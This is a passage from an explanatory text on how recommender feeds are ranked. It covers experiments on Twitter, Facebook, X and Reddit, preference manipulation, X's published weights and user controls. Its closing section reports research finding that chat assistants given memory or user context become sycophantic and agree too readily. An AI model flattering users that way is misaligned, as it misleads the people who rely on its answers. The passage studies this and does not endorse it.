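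In 2022, Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell trained a model on records of past interactions to predict how a new recommender would shift users' preferences, so that a company could check before launch. They also penalised a recommender for moving preferences outside a range of "safe shifts", such as the changes that would have happened without its influence. In tests with simulated users, the penalised system avoided manipulation and still produced engagement.

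Evidence from deployed systems is much more limited. Some companies do optimise over longer periods. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that YouTube had introduced a reinforcement-learning system designed to increase engagement over time by predicting which recommendations would expand people's tastes. Minmin Chen, a Google researcher, said it had raised views across the site by nearly 1 per cent. Expanding people's tastes may serve them, but the system also gains engagement by changing what they like.

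In an experiment on Spotify reported in 2020, David Holtz and colleagues found that personalised podcast recommendations increased listening by 29 per cent and made each person's listening about 12 per cent less varied. But people may have listened differently just because they were shown different podcasts. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) describe the experimental findings on variety as often conflicting. In their simulation of an online shop, recommendations made each person's purchases more varied but concentrated total sales on fewer products.

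To detect a change in preferences, researchers would have to assign people to different recommenders and then measure their views or choices under identical conditions. In 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues ran four experiments close to this design, with nearly 9,000 people on a site that imitated YouTube. Slanted recommendations had little effect on people's political opinions. The exposure was short, so the result doesn't rule out slow change over years, and nobody had trained the recommendations to change minds. No published study has shown a deployed recommender making its users more predictable so that they are easier to serve. Russell's mechanism is plausible and easy to produce in a simulation, but its size in real life is unknown.

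### Which self should the system serve?

If a recommender can change what people want, the goal of giving them what they want doesn't fully specify what it should do. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that recommenders lack a coherent normative foundation and challenge the usual account that a system estimates users' preferences and finds items that are good for them.

Suppose a woman rates pop music 6 out of 10 and opera 2. If a music service keeps playing her pop, her ratings will not change. If it plays her opera for a year, she will come to rate opera 9 and pop 3. Many people would call that an education. If conspiracy videos took the place of opera and her ratings changed by the same amount, most people would call it manipulation. A formula that uses only the ratings therefore cannot distinguish education from manipulation.

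The system could follow a user's current tastes and update as they change, which is roughly what most feeds do. If she now likes pop, it would play pop. This respects her choices but does not protect her if the feed itself changes her tastes, since each day's recommendations will suit that day's preferences. Holding the system to the tastes she had when she joined would prevent that, but it would also treat her at forty as she was at twenty.

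A rule that recommenders should serve the user's future self would justify any change thorough enough to make her approve of it afterwards. The rule favours recommending opera to a user who would later be grateful for it, but a user whom recommendations had turned into a conspiracy theorist would be grateful too.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person making such a decision should give weight to her past, present and future selves. If only the present and later selves count, and count equally, pop beats opera by 6 to 5.5. If the later self gets 60 per cent of the weight, opera beats pop by 6.2 to 6. A person can choose those weights for herself, but a company that chose them for her would be deciding who she should become.

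Carroll and his co-authors' "safe shifts" avoid the weights by comparing a user with what she would have become without the recommender's influence. That baseline is hard to define because friends, radio stations and other apps also influence her, and it is not guaranteed to be good. Ekstrand and Willemsen would ask which tastes she wants to have. If she hopes to learn about music and dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, her answer would distinguish opera from conspiracy videos. But people may describe their ambitions as unreliably as their tastes, and a feed that can change her tastes may also change her ambitions.

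In 2024 Carroll, Dragan, Russell and others compared eight formal answers to the problem. Each either allowed influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be much use. The cautious ones let a system change someone only if all the relevant selves would approve. The woman's present self prefers pop, so a system following this rule would never play her opera unless she asked for it.

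## 2018–2026: experiments that changed what feeds optimise

If engagement does not accurately reflect what people want, a feed that ranks posts by something else should suit them better. Researchers have tested this in randomised experiments.

These experiments usually report results in standard deviations (SD), which measure a change against how much people's answers ordinarily vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.5 SD moves an average person past 19 per cent of the population, 0.1 SD past 4 per cent, and 0.03 SD past about 1 per cent.

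### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the site's algorithm had chosen for them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants saw both sets shuffled together and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. The resulting paper, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), compares engagement ranking with chronological order for the same person on the same day.

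The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD). Readers said these tweets made them feel worse about the other side (0.17 SD). Readers also felt happier, angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected the algorithm to make people happier and less angry, since companies select algorithms that keep users coming back.

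Participants wanted the algorithm's tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06 SD), but they wanted its political tweets less (0.18 SD). Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the site, so for politics, people's behaviour conflicted with their stated preferences.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the reader wanted more like it, −1 if they did not and 0 if they were indifferent, then kept the ten highest-scoring of about twenty tweets. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's, almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. A feed built on what people say they want may therefore be calmer but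 more one-sided.

A small change to how ties were broken largely avoided the problem. With only three possible answers, many tweets tied, and the researchers had ordered these at random. When they instead favoured the less hostile of two equally wanted tweets, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more from their own side. However, this version of the ranking depends in large part on the researchers' own view of what is good for public debate.

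Nobody used the stated-preference feed. The researchers assembled it afterwards from a small pool, half of which an engagement algorithm had picked, so a platform with thousands of candidates might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. The standard deviations here describe variation between answers about single tweets, so they can't be compared directly with the effects on general attitudes measured in longer experiments.

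### Engagement and chronological order on Facebook and Instagram

The best-known test of a different feed took place during the 2020 American election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to study more than 20,000 volunteers on each platform. From 24 September to 23 December, some volunteers had a chronological feed and the rest kept the usual algorithm.

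People with chronological feeds spent about a fifth less time on Facebook. They saw more political posts on both platforms, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language but 69 per cent more material from untrustworthy sources. The chronological feed had no detectable effect on their political knowledge or on affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other).

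Two companion experiments changed the Facebook feed in other ways. In one, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). Those users saw more posts from the other political side and less uncivil language, but none of eight attitude measures changed. In the other experiment, removing reshared posts lowered people's knowledge of the news by 0.07 standard deviations and did not change polarisation.

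The experiments could have missed an effect on affective polarisation as large as a typical year's increase in the United States. Their margin of error was about 0.03 SD either way, and Levi Boxell and colleagues estimate that affective polarisation there rose by about 1.1 SD between 1978 and 2020, or just under 0.03 SD a year.

### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

Facebook also changed its algorithm while the experiment was running. Around the election it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, partly to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Using a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) found in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent in a period overlapping with the experiment. The experiment therefore compared the chronological feed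 with an algorithm that was showing less untrustworthy news than usual.

By a rough calculation, the emergency measures could account for about half of the reported reduction in untrustworthy material. The algorithmic feed in the experiment contained 41 per cent less of this material than the chronological one, or 59 units for every 100. If the measures had cut the algorithmic feed's figure by 24 per cent, it would have been about 78 without them (59/0.76), so Facebook's ordinary algorithm would have reduced untrustworthy material by only 22 per cent. The true figure is uncertain because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the experiment began several weeks before the measures took effect.

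*Science* published the criticism in September 2024 together with a letter from the original researchers, who had already cautioned in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

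The criticism is a good reason to doubt that Facebook's everyday algorithm protects people from misinformation as well as the experiment suggested. It is a weaker objection to the finding on polarisation, since nobody has shown that the emergency measures changed how people felt about the parties. Bagchi and colleagues also point out that academics must register their plans in advance, while platforms need not register changes to their algorithms. They say a company that knew it was being studied could therefore improve its feed during the study, but they don't claim that Facebook did.

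### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Nearly everyone in the Meta experiments had used an algorithmic feed for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues wondered whether an algorithm might have effects that switching it off would not undo. In summer 2023, without X's cooperation, they paid 4,965 active American X users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. X let users choose between the two, and about a quarter of the participants were already using the chronological feed.

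The effects, measured in standard deviations, depended on which feed people started with. An asterisk marks effects statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Objection to criminal investigations of Donald Trump | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
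| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Among people who began with a chronological feed, 25 per cent of those who switched to an algorithmic feed called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who did not switch. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the difference.

The asymmetry probably arose because the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, particularly those of conservative activists. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had turned the algorithm on contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not. People who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts it introduced, which may also explain why chronological feeds had so little effect on Facebook users.

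Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that also make them respond differently. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits, but they could not adjust for unrecorded ones, such as a desire for control. The result also depends on only about 1,200 people.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the ranking objective. Posts in X's algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, and fewer than half as many came from news organisations. An engagement objective could produce that mixture, but X's algorithm also included other rules, such as the bonus for paying subscribers, and participants experienced their combined effect.

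### Moving hostile posts down the feed

A more direct approach is to leave the algorithm in place and change where one kind of post appears in the feed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X in the summer of 2024 and reported the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published a later version in 2025.

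Their browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including hatred of the other party, support for partisan violence, opposition to cooperation between parties and biased treatment of facts. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average feed.

The 1,256 participants took part in one of two experiments, each with its own control group. After three days with an unaltered feed, the extension either moved hostile posts far down the feed or inserted extra ones for a week. On a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. When asked inside the feed, the first group also reported less anger while reading, by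 5 points out of 100. This change in mood had disappeared by the final survey.

Removing hostile posts and adding them had opposite effects, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The sizes of the effects are much less certain. The plausible range for the warming effect was 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Removing 91 per cent of hostile posts also had about as large an effect as adding 23 per cent more, so either the inserted posts were unusually powerful or the estimates are rough.

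The 2024 version reported no significant effect on engagement, but a sample of this size could easily miss a commercially important loss. People who favour such changes have nonetheless cited it as evidence that platforms could adopt them at no cost. According to ScienceBlog's summary of the published study, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, though they reacted to a slightly higher share of the posts they saw.

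### Approval from people who usually disagree

Ranking hostile posts lower requires a definition of hostility. Bridging-based ranking avoids the need for one by favouring items approved by people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes, X's system for attaching corrections to misleading posts, which Stefan Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter described in 2022. Community Notes uses this scoring only to choose which notes to display, but the same idea could be used to order the feed.

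The method is a variant of the matrix factorisation that contestants used for the Netflix Prize. It predicts user *u*'s rating of note *n* as:

r̂ = μ + bᵤ + bₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average rating, bᵤ is how generous the user is, and fᵤ × fₙ is how well the note's slant matches the user's viewpoint. bₙ is the approval that neither generosity nor shared viewpoint explains. Community Notes scores the note by bₙ, after estimating and discarding the matching term that Netflix's contestants needed to predict what a particular person would like.

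Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning users rate two notes. The first satisfies 90 per cent of the left and 10 per cent of the right, and the second satisfies 70 per cent of each. The first wins a simple count by 74 votes to 70. Let fᵤ be 1 for the left and −1 for the right, and ignore the terms for the average and for generosity. The first note's ratings then fit a bₙ of 0.5 and a slant of 0.4, since 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The second note's ratings fit a bₙ of 0.7 and a slant of 0, so it wins because its bₙ is higher.

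The system infers viewpoints from patterns of past ratings, without being told who is on the left, so it will find whatever division best explains those ratings. It also penalises large values of bₙ more heavily than large values of *f*, which makes it attribute approval to shared viewpoint wherever it can. The method doesn't check whether a note is true, so a false claim that both sides believe would score higher than an accurate one that half the users reject.

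Participants at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop reported evidence that approval from varied users is a good sign of a post's quality. A feed could also use software to predict which posts would bridge a divide, without waiting for anyone to react.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest independent trial of new ranking rules tested several versions of this idea. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) invited other researchers to propose algorithms, chose three entries with the help of expert judges and added two of their own. A browser extension then changed what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. The analysis covers 9,386 Americans randomly assigned to one of the five algorithms or to their normal feeds.

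| Ranker | What it did | Effect on polarisation (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts that a classifier scored highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but subtracted scores for insults, moral outrage and similar qualities | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which, for example, a liberal takes a conservative position | Not significant |
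| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted stories from 95 credible news sources of varied politics, up to 15 per cent of the feed | −0.044 |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation. Taken together, the rankers reduced it by 0.027 SD and narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. An effect of 0.027 SD is about the size of the margin of error in the Meta experiments, so the two sets of results may not conflict.

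The researchers had named ten outcomes in advance. Three changed, namely polarisation, time spent, and an index of people's experiences on the platforms, which got worse by 0.038 SD. Measures of well-being, news knowledge, empathy and support for political violence did not change. Even if none of the rankers had any effect, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one of ten independent outcomes would be significant at the 5 per cent level. The reduction in polarisation was significant only at that level, while the decline in experience was significant at the 1 per cent level. The evidence that these feeds made the platforms less pleasant is therefore, if anything, stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarisation.

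The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers accounted for most of the worse experiences. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own account, offers two explanations: the rankers had no real user testing, and news about the other side may be "a downer". Combining bridging with fewer toxic posts lowered polarisation without a significant decline in experience, which makes it the most promising of the five.

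On average, the rankers cut use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, and raised use of X by 0.32 minutes, for a net loss of about 15 seconds a day across the three. Stray and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume every platform already has the best available balance between profit and public benefit. The increase on X supports this conclusion, although they do not know why it happened.

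The trial is weaker evidence for bridging-based ranking in particular. Only one of the five rankers, Diverse Approval, ranked posts by approval from both Democrats and Republicans, and it used a language model's predictions of that approval rather than actual votes. It had no significant effect on polarisation, and its users spent less time on X. Add News, which had the largest effect, does not use bridging. However, the trial was too small to tell the five rankers apart, so it does not show that bridging works less well than the others.

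### What companies found in their own tests

Companies run far more of these experiments than academics do, on many more users, but they publish few of them. The workshop report by Cunningham and colleagues is the fullest account. It presents evidence that adding non-engagement signals, such as survey answers or quality ratings, to engagement ranking can raise retention further.

Using such signals often reduces engagement at first. A company that demotes clickbait loses clicks the same day, but people need time to learn that the remaining posts are worth opening. According to Stray and colleagues, industry experience suggests that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm.

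Suppose a change reduces each user's engagement by 2 per cent but raises monthly user retention from 95 to 95.2 per cent. A two-week test will show a loss. But the user base shrinks more slowly with the change, and from the tenth month the extra users more than make up for the lower engagement per user.

YouTube saw this pattern when it stopped recommending tabloid-style videos. Facebook saw something similar in a test of notifications that lasted about a year. People who received only a few of the most relevant notifications visited less at first, but by the end they were using the app more than people who received them all.

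Not every ranking signal wins back the engagement it loses, as Facebook's "good for the world" ranking showed. Whether it does probably depends on who benefits, since a demotion that mainly protects other people gives the user no reason to visit more often.

A company that adopts only the signals that raise retention is still maximising retention. It uses the surveys to predict what will keep people coming back, and will drop them when they don't help. The published cases may also be unrepresentative, because companies have more reason to describe quality improvements that helped the business than ones they abandoned.

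In line with the results of the academic trials, the workshop's participants believed that ranking changes can alter how often users report particular experiences, such as harassment, but seldom shift well-being, polarisation or overall satisfaction enough for an ordinary A/B test to detect.

### Self-control, and leaving altogether

Retention also counts people who return against their own wishes. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use, based on an experiment that changed people's incentives but not their feeds. For three weeks, the economists paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Use fell by 56 minutes a day and was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended.

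The app that let other participants set their own daily limits cut their use by 22 minutes a day, or about 16 per cent. Someone who already used their phone as much as they wished would not need such limits. The estimate of 31 per cent is higher because it is what the economists' model predicts if the problem disappeared completely, and the limits only partly solved it.

If the figure is roughly right, people would have preferred to spend nearly a third of the minutes that a watch-time objective rewards elsewhere. The figure doesn't show how much of the problem is due to ranking, because a chronological feed on a phone is also easy to open out of habit.

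Experiments in which people leave a platform suggest how much a better feed could improve their mood. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues) compared people who left for the six weeks before the 2020 election with people who left for only the first of those weeks. Leaving for all six weeks improved a combined index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD for Facebook users and 0.041 SD for Instagram users.

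If giving up Facebook entirely improves mood by only 0.06 SD, it is unsurprising that reordering posts has no detectable effect on well-being. But a feed that removed only the harmful part could in principle help people more than leaving would, because people who leave also lose whatever they enjoyed.

### A longer list of aims

Most of these trials measured engagement, mood and political attitudes. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2023) asked what else a recommender might aim for. The group, which included staff from Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, combined four earlier compilations of values with suggestions from a workshop of about 40 people, nearly all based in the United States. They then added ideas from other traditions, such as African philosophies that emphasise bonds between people.

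The table gives examples from each of their six themes. Their appendix suggests indicators for every value, but the table's last column lists measures that the feed and deactivation experiments used.

| Theme | Examples of values | Measures in recent experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Usefulness, control, agency | Whether people want more posts like this one |
| Well-being | Connection, mental health, personal growth, entertainment | Survey index of happiness, depression and anxiety |
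| Legal and human rights | Privacy, freedom of expression, fairness, transparency | None |
| Public discourse | Accuracy, diversity, knowledge, tolerance | Share of untrustworthy sources, share of posts from the other side, news quizzes, feeling thermometers |
| Safety | Safety, security | Support for political violence |
| Societal values | Labour, tradition, environmental sustainability | None |

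Two rows are empty, partly because these values aren't specific to any one user. Listeners can report in a survey whether they enjoyed a song. But fairness to musicians depends on how the system distributes attention among all the musicians, so an experiment that assigns feeds to individual listeners wouldn't measure it.

The values also conflict. Stray and his co-authors ask what a recommender should do if it can infer that someone has an eating disorder and that person asks for dieting videos. Showing the videos respects the person's control over their feed, but refusing may protect their health, and even making the inference invades their privacy. They also mention research showing that fake controls can make users more satisfied, so asking people whether they feel in control would be a poor way to measure whether they are.

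The list doesn't include a way to weigh one value against another, and the paper treats designing a fair process for this as an open problem. The list is useful even without such a process, because a company that measures only engagement can't see which other values it is giving up.

### What the trials could not change

Piccardi and colleagues' experiment shows that the effects of changing a feed shrink quickly for outcomes less directly tied to it. Removing nearly all the hostile posts changed people's feelings towards the other party only slightly. Feeds are one of many influences on what people think of a political party, and most posts have nothing to do with politics.

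The effects could also be larger if a whole platform changed its ranking. The browser extensions worked only on computers, while most people use social media on their phones, and each participant's friends kept their normal feeds. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, explain that a control group is never fully isolated, because its members respond to the choices of people in the treatment group. If a calmer feed leads someone to share fewer insults, their friends in the control group benefit too, and the measured difference shrinks.

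The most important omission is the effect on people who write posts. When Facebook introduced meaningful social interactions, political parties said they changed their tone to suit it. No party will change its tone because a few thousand volunteers have a different feed. A trial that assigns feeds to individuals therefore measures how people react to a different selection of existing posts, but not changes in what others publish. To measure those changes, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole countries or communities and compare them with others.

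This effect could also undermine reforms. Publishers learned to provoke comments when feeds rewarded comments, and they might learn to imitate compassion or curiosity if a classifier rewarded those qualities. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's organisers expect creators to become more constructive instead, but a six-month trial that creators didn't know about can't support either prediction.

Outside researchers have also had to work with the posts an engagement algorithm selects. The Prosocial extension received 30 to 50 posts at a time from each platform and could reorder them, remove some or add a few others. It could not search the platform's billions of other posts for ones that scored well on the new objective. Several members of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender for Bluesky and related social networks. It would let them choose which posts to consider as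 well as how to order them.

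## 2022–2026: feeds that take instructions, and assistants that personalise

Large language models gave recommender systems new evidence besides behaviour. A system could now judge a post by its content before anyone had reacted to it, and it could act on requests written in ordinary sentences. Both abilities resemble those of the librarian Elaine Rich set out to imitate in 1979. But companies have used the same technology for a different aim, predicting engagement more accurately.

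### Three uses of language models in ranking

Collaborative filtering works badly for a post that nobody has reacted to yet. A language model can turn the text of a new post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The recommender can then show the post to people who liked posts with similar embeddings. A language model can also label posts by topic or flag them as spam.

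The second use borrows the design of a language model without its knowledge of language. Such a model learns by predicting the next word of a text from the words before it. A recommender can use the same type of neural network, a transformer, to predict a person's next action from a long record of earlier ones:

P(next action | item₁, action₁, …, itemₙ, actionₙ, new item)

Basic matrix factorisation summarised all of Joe's ratings in one list of factors and ignored their order, which a transformer can use. If somebody who normally watches football has opened three videos about dripping taps this morning, a transformer can predict interest in a fourth. In 2024 Jiaqi Zhai and colleagues at Meta described such a system in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, a title that also fairly sums up the revealed-preference view. The system had 1.5 trillion parameters and improved results in live tests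 by 12.4 per cent.

The third use is to accept requests. A language model can convert "more cats, less politics" into topics for the ranking system to raise or lower. A simple way to apply the request is:

final score = engagement score + λ × match with the request

Suppose an argument about an election has an engagement score of 0.9 and a cat photo has 0.4. The company sets λ, the weight given to the user's request. If λ is 0.3, a request for cats raises the photo's score to 0.7, still below the argument's. The photo ranks first only if λ is above 0.5.

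### X's code, and what it rewards

X calls its current ranking model "Grok-based", after the language model made by Elon Musk's AI company. X explains in its May 2026 documentation that engineers adapted the transformer from Grok-1 and that it learns what is relevant from each person's record of likes, replies and shares. The documented ranker looks up posts in a table of learned values, so despite its name it does not read them as a person would. A separate service called Grox examines the content of posts to detect spam, sort them into categories and enforce X's rules.

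X also states that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. Engineers no longer have to guess which facts about a post matter, but they still decide which reactions to predict and how much weight to give each one.

X published this code in stages. The January 2026 release left out the weights and the training data, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called that release "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). In August X added the weights and a page where frequent posters can check whether its systems have labelled their posts or accounts. The new code was 10 to 15 times larger than the old, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

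X still keeps some parts private. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026) describes a spam detector that can cut a reply's score to zero. X withheld the instructions it gives to the detector's language model, saying that spammers would exploit them, which is reasonable given Goodhart's law. It also released only a small demonstration version of the ranking model, so outsiders have the weights but not the predictions, as they did after Twitter's 2023 release.

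Peter Mick, an X user who studies each release with the help of an AI model, listed the weights as of early December 2026. X has not confirmed his reading.

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reply between two people who follow each other | 20 |
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Like | 0.708 |
| Opening the post and staying at least ten seconds | 0.385 |
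| Opening the post | 0.274 |
| Block | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −55.72 |
| Mute | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

A predicted "not interested" cancels about 79 equally likely likes, so the formula accounts for what people dislike. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the weight for "not interested" was −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September and −52.272 in mid-October. Each change made the penalty exactly 10 per cent larger, which suggests that staff were adjusting it by hand.

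The most interesting change came in November, when X added labels for posts that appear to bait people into replying, sharing or clicking. Its code describes a rule that gives no weight to predicted replies to posts labelled as reply bait. Facebook announced a similar measure in December 2017, saying it would demote posts that baited people into commenting or sharing, but publishers still learned to provoke comments with divisive material. Mick could not confirm that X had switched its rule on, but the rule shows how a system that reads posts could correct one that only counts reactions to them.

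X is also moving towards an older objective, the time people spend on posts. In October 2026 Musk said X was improving its predictions of how long people look at a post and whether they read to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). X did not explain how much these predictions would count. Arvind Narayanan had praised Twitter's 2023 formula partly because it did not appear to reward posts that people only paused over.

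### Telling the feed what to show

Instagram introduced a tool called "Your Algorithm" for its short videos in December 2025 and had extended it to the whole app by June 2026. It shows people an AI-written summary of the topics that influence their recommendations and lets them add topics or ask for more or less of one. A post recommended because of a listed interest carries a label such as "From Running" (Instagram, *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*, 2025). In the 1990s, Pattie Maes and Judy Kay asked for user models that people could see and correct, and this tool is the largest attempt yet to provide one. But the summary covers only topics, not predictions about behaviour, such as whether someone will watch angry videos for longer than calm ones.

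Users of Threads, Meta's text-based network, had been jokingly writing posts that asked the algorithm for better recommendations, and in February 2026 Meta turned the practice into a working feature. Anyone can now post "dear algo" followed by a request, and other users can repost it to apply it to their own feeds. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) suggests asking for more posts about a basketball game while it is being played, or fewer about a television series the user hasn't finished. Requests last three days, according to Engadget's *Meta turned Threads algorithm complaints into an official feature*. This is long enough for a basketball game, but someone with a lasting preference, such as never seeing posts about sick pets, would have to repeat the request about 120 times a year.

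Bluesky, a smaller network, lets people replace the ranking altogether. Since 2023, anyone has been able to build a feed by running a program that returns an ordered list of posts when the app requests one. The builder chooses the feed's objective, and users choose which feeds to read. One popular feed, Quiet Posters, shows posts from followed accounts that seldom post. A ranking designed to maximise engagement would tend to bury these posts. In 1994, GroupLens similarly let readers change the program that ordered their articles while still using the GroupLens predictions.

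In 2025 Omar El Malki and colleagues tested Bonsai, a tool that builds Bluesky feeds from written descriptions of what a person wants. The 15 participants successfully used it to find new material and filter out toxic posts, but using it took more effort than they were used to.

### Do the controls work?

The largest test of feed controls predates these tools. In *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) studied YouTube for the Mozilla Foundation with 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a button to each video for rejecting it. The researchers randomly assigned each volunteer to a group, which determined whether pressing the button sent YouTube a "dislike", another kind of negative feedback, or nothing. They then counted how often YouTube went on to recommend similar videos.

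Screen Rant reported that, compared with sending no feedback, YouTube's "dislike" button reduced unwanted recommendations by 12 per cent and "don't recommend channel" reduced them by 43 per cent. Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds* reported that "not interested" prevented only 11 per cent.

YouTube replied that the researchers had misunderstood the buttons, which act on a particular video or channel and do not block a whole topic (summarised in TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*). This explains why blocking a channel worked best. In saying this, YouTube also conceded much of the complaint, since a person who rejects one video of a street fight probably wants fewer videos of street fights.

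A later test found a much larger effect. In a study published in 2024, Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick, who had led the GroupLens paper thirty years earlier, created artificial YouTube users that each watched many videos on one topic and then tried to get rid of it. Pressing "not interested" repeatedly removed 88 per cent of the topic's videos from the home page on average. The two results are compatible, because a control can be effective for someone who persists and still do little for most people who try it. The artificial users had a short history and pressed the button again and again, whereas Mozilla's volunteers had years of viewing history and rejected videos when they felt like it.

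Many people never try to adjust their feeds. In a survey of 300 American adults who used YouTube, Liu and his co-authors found that 44 per cent did not know the "not interested" button existed. Platform staff at the 2024 workshop said that a few per cent of users used any such control. Instagram's announcement of "Your Algorithm" contains no usage figures. Social Media Today predicted that most people would ignore the tool, and added that this could reassure Meta, because recommended videos were driving its growth in engagement. The prediction is an opinion, but it fits the earlier evidence. A simple and prominent switch may get more use, since about a quarter of the participants in the X experiment of 2023 were already using the chronological feed.

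### What Meta tells users, engineers and investors

Meta describes its recommender differently to different audiences. It tells users on its *User Control* page that they can "shape" what they see by entering their preferences. Zhai and colleagues, writing for engineers, presented a model that predicts actions, and judged it by the improvement in live tests. Mark Zuckerberg told investors on an October 2025 earnings call that better recommendations had increased time spent during the quarter by 5 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Threads.

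All three accounts can be true. A feed that shows people more of what interests them may well hold them for longer, and Zuckerberg also credited the gains to higher-quality content. But the figure Meta gave investors was for minutes spent. As in Jon Kleinberg and colleagues' model, an increase in time spent could mean that content became more valuable or just harder to stop viewing. For outsiders to tell which, Meta would have to publish what users in the same tests said about their time.

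### Assistants that remember

A chat assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT writes its answers instead of selecting them from a stock of posts, but it is still a personalisation system because it can give two people different answers to the same question. Its user model is called memory. In April 2025 OpenAI extended this from a list of saved facts, which users could read and delete, to whatever the system found useful in all their past conversations. Users could switch the new feature off, but they did not get a complete list of what it had inferred.

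An assistant with a good memory saves people from repeating themselves and can fit explanations to what they already know, but memory can also make it too agreeable. In 2025, Shomik Jain and colleagues tested several models using two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. They found that giving a model context about the user tended to make it agree too readily, and that summaries like those that memory features store had the largest effect.

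Companies train assistants with a weighted combination of reward signals, much as they rank feeds with a weighted combination of predicted reactions. The assistant writes several responses, each response gets a score from the combined signals, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like a response among the things the company considers.

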